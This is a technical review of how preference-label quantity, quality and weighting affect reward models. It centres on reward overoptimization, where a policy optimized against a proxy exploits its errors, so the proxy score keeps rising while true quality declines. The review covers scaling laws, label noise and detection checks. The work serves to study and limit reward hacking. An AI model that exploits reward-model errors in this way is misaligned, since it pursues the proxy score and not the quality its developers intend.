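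The team tested this on 155,577 votes from Arena users, with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters. One target was a set of 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialized prompts, and the team tested on another 547 such votes. Learned weights lowered the test loss at every dataset size. They also undid most of the damage from adding votes that Arena suspected came from bots.

One test of synthetic labels used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the same pairs of responses that people had voted on. It compared training on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels, and on both together. With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss, followed by the mixture and then the Gemini labels. With learned weights, the Gemini labels did nearly as well as the human ones, and the mixture did better than either.

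This is nearly the relabeling comparison described above, because both sets are random samples from one pool. The human labels did better with fewer than half as many examples. If all the errors were random, the equal-weight results would imply that a Gemini label was worth at most about an eighth of a human one (own calculation). But Arena voters have their own tastes, which would give the human training labels an advantage on a target made of Arena votes.

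Learned weights measure usefulness for the target, not accuracy. A second target contained science, mathematics and coding pairs labeled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. On this target, unweighted training on the Arena votes gave a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every pair a 50% chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. The votes with low weights weren't necessarily wrong, since many of them probably concerned other subjects.

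Weighting pairs did better than discarding them in the one direct comparison. On the same science target, weighting the whole pool reached a loss of 0.578, while the best of three methods that keep only the most helpful pairs reached 0.619. When two of those methods kept only a small share of the pairs, the remaining labels tended to favor longer responses, which may have taught the reward model to use length as a shortcut.

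Trusted pairs can be used to learn the weights or added directly to the training data. Driss and colleagues tried several ways of dividing a fixed number of science pairs between these two uses. At every budget, test loss was lowest when they used 250 pairs to learn the weights and trained on the rest.

The method requires extra computing, which its results justified over simpler methods only after at least four complete training runs. To reduce this computing, the team also trained a rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text. They trained the rule with the small model on 50,000 pairs, and it lowered the loss for models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on about 110,000 votes they hadn't used to train it. Most of these results measure loss rather than accuracy, so part of the gain may come from less overconfident predictions.

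### When cheap labels stop helping

Cheap labels help most when the developer has few original labels. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) labeled pairs with simple rules, such as preferring the response that was longer, contained more numbers or had a more positive tone. A statistical model combined the rules' outputs into one label per pair, with a confidence level. They then added the most confident labels to sets of original labels of different sizes and trained a small reward model. The table shows the reward model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, before and after the best-performing addition.

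| Dataset | Accuracy of the rules | Original labels | Originals only | With rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 7,236 | 56.1 | no gain |
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 14,472 | 59.5 | no gain |
| UltraFeedback | 57% | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 57% | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| MT-Bench | 68% | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

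On HH-RLHF, the rules stopped helping between 3,000 and 7,000 original labels. On UltraFeedback, doubling the number of original labels cut the gain from 2.1 points to 0.4. These are the best results from several settings, chosen on the same test pairs used for scoring, so the smaller gains may be partly luck.

Adding too many rule labels lowered the score. With 2,419 original UltraFeedback labels, adding 21,242 rule labels reduced it from 61.3 to 59.3. This roughly matches the arithmetic for mixtures. If the original labels are treated as correct and the rule labels as 57% accurate, the combined set is equivalent to only about 1,150 original labels. Based on the slope between the team's two smallest UltraFeedback sets, that would lower the score by 2.6 points, compared with the 2.1 they measured (own calculation).

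Adding 16,522 rule labels to only 989 original ones gave the best score on MT-Bench, which looks like an exception. Hauptvogel and colleagues generated new responses for this test, and the new prompts may have helped. But choosing the longer response agrees with the MT-Bench annotators 70% of the time, and the rule labels would have taught the model to favor length, which improves its score on this test. With only 386 test pairs, each score also has a standard error of about 2 points (own calculation).

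### Before discarding data

The first comparison to run is between the curated set and a random subset of the same size. If training on the random subset works equally well, the selection has saved computing time but hasn't improved the data. The curated-set results from Skywork and Collaborative Reward Modeling don't include this comparison, although a random half of HH-RLHF would be unlikely to beat the full dataset.

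The developer should first remove training prompts that overlap with the tests, then test both subsets on several benchmarks, with scores for each category, and on pairs from their own application. To remove overlap, the second Skywork team dropped every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. On inspection, about 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

Then the developer can have experts relabel about 100 clear pairs from those the filter would remove. If fewer than about 30% of the labels are wrong, the pairs are probably worth keeping. If more than half are wrong, reversing the labels makes more sense than discarding the pairs. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points (own calculation), so a result near either threshold should be checked with a larger sample. If the experts set most of the pairs aside as too close to call, the filter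 has been selecting difficult pairs rather than mislabeled ones.

Comparing response lengths and topics before and after filtering also helps. Magpie made up 93% of Skywork's pool and 73% of its final selection, and half of the remaining Magpie pairs were about mathematics. A developer building a writing assistant would probably want a different selection from the same pool.

When the quality of an entire source is in doubt, four training runs with its labels weighted at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 are usually enough to choose a weight. Even if 0 works best, the pairs are worth storing, because the best weight depends on the target, and a later reward model may have a different target.

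## Setting the budget to delay overoptimization

A reward model that ranks most test pairs correctly can still fail when a developer uses it to search through thousands of responses, because the search turns up the responses it overrates. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses and a description of a tornado from 100. The proxy's own score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two picks, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

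Results on single prompts are erratic. From 30,000 responses, the same proxy picked one about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. But averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rises and then falls smoothly as optimization increases. The labels affect how high the peak is and how much optimization it takes to reach it.

### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of $d = \sqrt{K}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward is

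$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

α is the rate at which gold reward rises at the start, and β measures how quickly the returns shrink. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak comes at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The team chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted new results well for up to 60,000.

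Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented figures). Sampling about 1,400 responses is then best, giving a K of 6.25 nats and a gain of 1.25. If a poorer dataset raises β to 0.25, the best number falls to about 150 responses and the gain drops to 1.0. A developer who doesn't notice and keeps sampling 1,400 gets 0.94. Cutting the number to 150 therefore recovers 0.06 of the 0.31 lost, and only a better reward model can recover the rest (own calculation).

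Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$, and uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. A limit on K found with best-of-n therefore doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. A limit on the proxy's score transfers better. Stiennon and colleagues found that human labelers rated the two methods' summaries about equally when the methods reached the same average proxy score, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy farther.

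A larger policy doesn't seem to need a better reward model. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both.

### More comparisons in the 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxies. Below about 2,000, proxies of every size learned almost nothing: their loss stayed near 0.693, the level of random guessing, and optimizing for their scores brought little gold reward. Above 2,000, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Larger proxies generally improved faster as comparisons were added, but they needed nearly as many to start improving. The team found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, although both changed smoothly with proxy size.

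Repeating the same data didn't help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684, with no change in gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a much better gold reward. This run processed as many comparisons as the four-pass run, so the gain came from the new labels and not from extra training updates.

The gold model labeled these pairs without error. If the threshold depends on how much information the labels carry, random flips would raise it. With 25% of labels flipped, the threshold would rise from 2,000 labels to about 8,000 (own calculation). Flips would therefore do the most harm to a developer with only a few thousand labels.

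Two proxies with the same validation loss may be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached it with more labels or a larger model. Gao and colleagues drew this hypothesis from their experiments but call the evidence weak. If it holds, a developer could compare purchases by their effect on validation loss, without running any optimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later studied DPO and two similar methods, in which the policy itself acts as the reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Among policies of the same size, they found no clear relationship between how accurately a policy ranked pairs and the quality of its summaries as judged by GPT-4. Separate reward models may behave differently, but choosing a dataset on held-out loss alone would be unwise.

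### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues found the formula that was missing in 2022. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The number of labels or the amount of optimization, whichever is smaller, limits the gain in gold reward. More optimization helps when labels are plentiful, but with few labels, gold reward stops improving however far optimization moves the policy.

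The proof uses a simplified setting where every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a share $p$ of these responses is relevant, and the policy has to choose one of them.

K limits how much a policy can favor good responses. A policy that chooses responses independently of their reward gets the average reward. To raise its average, it has to put more probability on the upper tail of the reward distribution. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by $g$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $g^2/2$ nats. With K nats, the gain is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is two standard deviations when K is 2.

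The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any of the others. Even if the labels revealed the exact reward of every response they covered, the policy could do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ that are relevant. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, so

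$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues then show that a real procedure can achieve at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the upper limit when the dataset and K are large. It uses all the comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives a full ranking of them. With 300,000 comparisons, it can rank 774 responses (own calculation). The policy then draws a random group of these responses, as large as K allows, and picks the highest-ranked one.

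K should therefore grow linearly with log M. For best-of-n, K is about $\ln n - 1$, so the number of responses, n, should grow as a power of the number of comparisons, M. The two limits put that power between one half and one. A developer who has tuned n to 1,000 and then quadruples the dataset should try values between 2,000 and 4,000 (own calculation).

### Testing the law

The team used a 4-billion-parameter model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. The 70-billion-parameter gold model then labeled the pairs. The team increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each proxy chose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192. For every dataset size, the team recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n.

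For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a line in $M$. The line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. The results hardly changed when the team replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting. This method gives each response a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

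The logarithm of M did almost as well, explaining 99.0% for the smallest proxy, because $\log M$ and its square root are nearly proportional over this range. The choice between them matters only for predictions beyond it. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 if the square root is right, and 37% if the logarithm is (own calculation). Under the square-root law, returns per doubling fall slowly, from 13% of the total improvement for the first doubling from 600 to 10% for the last one, to 300,000 (own calculation).

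The formula's fit is better established than the explanation for it. In the proof, the policy learns only about responses that appear in the comparisons, but none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the proxies must have generalized from other prompts. Gold rewards also weren't normally distributed on the four prompts the team examined. The formula may well be useful anyway, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will hold for other data.

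The peaks are also a best case, because the team found the best n by looking at the gold reward. A developer who has only human labels can't see the gold reward curve and will usually stop too early or too late.

### When a third of the labels differ

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. They drew each label at random with its Bradley–Terry probability instead of always preferring the response with the higher gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The same law still fitted, though less closely. With best-of-n, it explained 95.1% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and 96.3% for the larger one. The plain logarithm explained slightly more for the smaller proxy, 95.4%, but chance could easily account for the difference.

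The theory predicts the same shape with noisy labels, because errors average out when each response is in many comparisons. It also predicts that the shape will emerge only with more data, which the team suggests is why the fit is looser.

The noise may have done harm even if the fit is close, because a lower curve can have the same shape. The paper doesn't report a data multiplier, but the horizontal distance between two curves in its appendix would give one. The curves plot peak gold reward against M, with and without noise.

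Putting 33.6% into $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ gives a multiplier of 9.3, but these labels, like those from Sun and colleagues' simulated labelers, show ordinary Bradley–Terry variation rather than random flips. Even compared with noiseless labels, 9.3 is too high, because the changed labels are mostly on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response loses little reward. At a reward gap of 3, a uniform flip rate of 33.6% would reverse a third of the labels, while Bradley–Terry variation reverses 5%. If reward gaps are normally distributed, with a spread that produces 33.6% disagreement, following the noisy labels gains 49% as much reward as always choosing the better response, compared with 33% under uniform flips at the same rate. For a simple linear reward model with far too little data, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of these shares, which suggests a multiplier of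 about 4 instead of 9 (own calculation). A developer who puts an overall disagreement rate into the formula will therefore usually overestimate the benefit of cleaner labels.

Randomly flipping 25% of the labels on evenly matched pairs also cuts the effective data fourfold, so 300,000 comparisons are equivalent to 75,000. The square root of log M then falls from 3.55 to 3.35, which undoes about a fifth of the improvement that the team measured from 600 comparisons to 300,000 (own calculation). This comparison is safer than assuming that gold reward is proportional to the square root of log M, because the fitted lines don't have to start at zero. Under that assumption, the peak would fall by about 6%, which understates the loss.

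### Selecting for errors

A developer who picks the response with the highest proxy score is partly picking for quality and partly for errors in its favor. Suppose the proxy's score for a response is its gold reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score $s$:

$$E[\text{gold} \mid s] = s\,\frac{V_{\text{gold}}}{V_{\text{gold}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

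The two $V$s are the variances of the gold reward and of the error. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, 80% of any lead in proxy score is real. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the effective sample size, so losing three-quarters of the effective data quadruples that variance. The two variances are then equal, and only half of the lead is real.

The table shows how this affects best-of-n, with gold reward in standard deviations. The last column adds a hypothetical group of unfamiliar responses (own calculation).

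| Responses sampled | Error variance 0.25 | Error variance 1 | Error variance 0.25, with 1% unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 2.7 | −0.7 |

With a quarter of the effective data, the gain is about 21% smaller at every n, but it never declines as n grows. A higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward, however large the random error is. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else makes their curves decline, either errors with a different distribution or errors of another kind.

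Aouad and colleagues' law gives the height of the peak in gold reward, but their theory doesn't produce a decline after it either. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the labels, so on average its gains are also gains in gold reward, and optimizing harder can't reduce the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues favor the explanation that optimization produces responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it in answers much longer than any in that data. They expect this to account for most of β, and independent random errors to reduce α.

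In the last column of the table, 1% of responses are of a kind that the reward model has rarely seen. Their gold reward is 2 lower on average, and the errors in their scores have a variance of 9. When the developer samples 10 or 100 responses, one of these rarely gets the highest score. Among 1,000 responses, a few of them usually have scores that are far too high, and one of them scores highest about a third of the time. Among 10,000, one of them scores highest most of the time, and the gold reward of the highest-scoring response is lower than that of a response chosen at random.

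Random labeling errors can contribute to this kind of decline by making the scores of unfamiliar responses even less reliable. A bias that labelers share is worse, because optimization then favors responses that fit the bias.

### Buying labels on what the policy now writes

The example also shows why it matters which responses the labels cover. Reducing the error variance on the unfamiliar kind from 9 to 0.25 takes 36 times as many labels for that kind. If 100 of 10,000 existing comparisons include an unfamiliar response, the developer needs 3,500 more that do. Only 1 in 100 randomly sampled comparisons would include one, so random sampling would take 350,000 new comparisons. About a third of the responses that the proxy picks as the best of 1,000 are unfamiliar, so 11,000 comparisons using those responses would be enough (own calculation).

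This is the case for fresh labels, meaning labels on the policy's current outputs, which the developer uses to retrain the reward model before optimizing further. Gao and colleagues calculated what their reinforcement learning curve implies for such a plan. The developer divides the total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each covering $d/k$ with a newly trained reward model. Each round gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\ln(d/k))$, and the $k$ rounds together gain

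$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

This adds $\beta d\ln k$ compared with a single round. Further rounds have diminishing returns, since going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Fresh labels also don't affect the loss from ordinary random errors, which is part of α.

The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round. With a fixed budget they won't be, because each round gets fewer new labels. But at $d = 10$, if α doesn't change, four rounds still beat one as long as β is less than 2.5 times its one-round value (own calculation). Retraining on all the labels collected so far should keep β well below that limit.

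No experiment here has tested this formula. It also assumes that distances add up from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when rounds become very short. The direct evidence for fresh labels comes from Meta and Anthropic, which found that reward models become less accurate on the outputs of an improved policy.

### Tests with human labels

Both sets of curves come from synthetic gold rewards. Real labelers have tastes and biases that a gold model may not share, and Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what people mark as preferred and what they want.

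In the closest test with people, *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers 3,000 dollars to label pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then optimized a 7-billion-parameter language model for the reward model's score, using reinforcement learning, best-of-n and a method that trains on best-of-n outputs. They used separate human judgments to measure how often the resulting outputs beat those of an OpenAI model. As the average proxy score increased, the win rate rose and then fell, the same pattern seen with gold models.

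The team repeated the experiment with AI labelers. The win rate again rose and then fell with a pool of 13 AI judges and a quarter of the labels flipped at random, but it kept rising with labels from a single, very consistent GPT-4 judge. That GPT-4 judge also scored the final responses, so the continued rise shows only that the proxy had learned that judge's preferences.

A further test varied the flip rate in the AI labels. Best-of-n showed a decline at 25% and 35% flips, but not at 0% or 17.5%. On evenly matched pairs, 10,000 labels with 17.5% flips are worth 4,225 clean ones, and with 25% flips they are worth 2,500 (own calculation). Overoptimization appeared when the effective dataset shrank to roughly the size at which Gao and colleagues' proxies had barely begun to learn. The match may be a coincidence, because the models and prompts differed.

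Dubois and colleagues chose 25% for their simulator because it was the smallest rate they tried that produced a decline, so it isn't an estimate of how often people err. It has still become a common setting. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses it to imitate human disagreement in a version of the gold-model setup.

The most useful result for a budget is a comparison of policies trained on different labels and judged by people:

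| Labels used for training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| AI pool with 25% flips | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

The policy trained on the pool's labels, including the flipped ones, gained nothing, while the same training with consistent AI labels gained 6 points. The flips may not explain the whole difference, because the pool also differed from the single judge in other ways. Training on human labels produced a larger gain still, although the crowdworkers disagreed with one another far more than the GPT-4 judge did with itself. The crowdworkers' labels presumably matched the taste of the people who judged the results, and greater consistency in labels from another source can't replace that match. Each win rate has a standard error of a little under 2 points, so the lead of the human labels over GPT-4's is suggestive at best.

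Human judges have seen the same pattern with newer methods. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning improved the responses by step 79, but they were much worse by step 158, even though the proxy's score rose throughout. In a separate experiment with a gold model, 15% label noise lowered the gold reward for every method tested.

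None of these tests varied the number of human labels or their error rate. There is good evidence that policies overoptimize reward models trained on human labels, but not that the peak moves with human data as the square-root-logarithmic law predicts.

### Where the next dollar goes

For random errors, the choice between more labels and cleaner ones depends on price. A developer with a data multiplier of 4 can restore the lost information by buying three more noisy labels for each one in the dataset, or by correcting each existing label once. Correcting a label is therefore worth up to three times the price of a new one, or in general up to the multiplier minus one times that price, if new pairs are free and the corrected labels have no errors (own calculation). Either purchase can turn a useless reward model into a useful one when the dataset has only a few thousand labels, but neither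 moves the peak much when the dataset is large.

To choose between these and fresh labels, the developer needs to know how the policy fails. People can compare its outputs at two or three levels of optimization. If quality is still rising, but much more slowly than the proxy's score, random error is the likely reason, and more or cleaner labels should help. If quality has started to fall, the developer can look for the cause in the responses with the highest proxy scores. If they are strange in ways the training pairs didn't cover, the money should go to fresh labels. If they share a trait that labelers are known to favor, such as length, the same labelers would repeat the mistake, so the developer needs different labelers or clearer instructions.

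A cheaper check needs no new labels. It uses two reward models trained on separate halves of the comparisons, like those used to estimate random error. The developer optimizes the policy for one model's score and tracks the other's. When the second score stops rising, the policy has begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. As before, this check can't detect a bias that both models share.

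Stopping sooner needs no new training labels and is the only option that works immediately. Developers can do it by choosing a smaller n, ending training early or raising the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a higher penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold reward attainable at a given K. The penalty can also be too high. When Ouyang and colleagues had people rate policies trained with different penalties, coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. With DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that policies with a loose KL constraint performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data, so a developer who saves only the final version can miss the best one.

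Finding the peak requires labels. If people prefer one version of a policy to another 55% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 780 comparisons, or about 2,200 if 20% of the judgments are randomly flipped (own calculation). Dubois and colleagues paid 242 dollars for 805 judgments of each model. At that price, checking three levels of optimization costs about 730 dollars, a quarter of what they spent on training labels.
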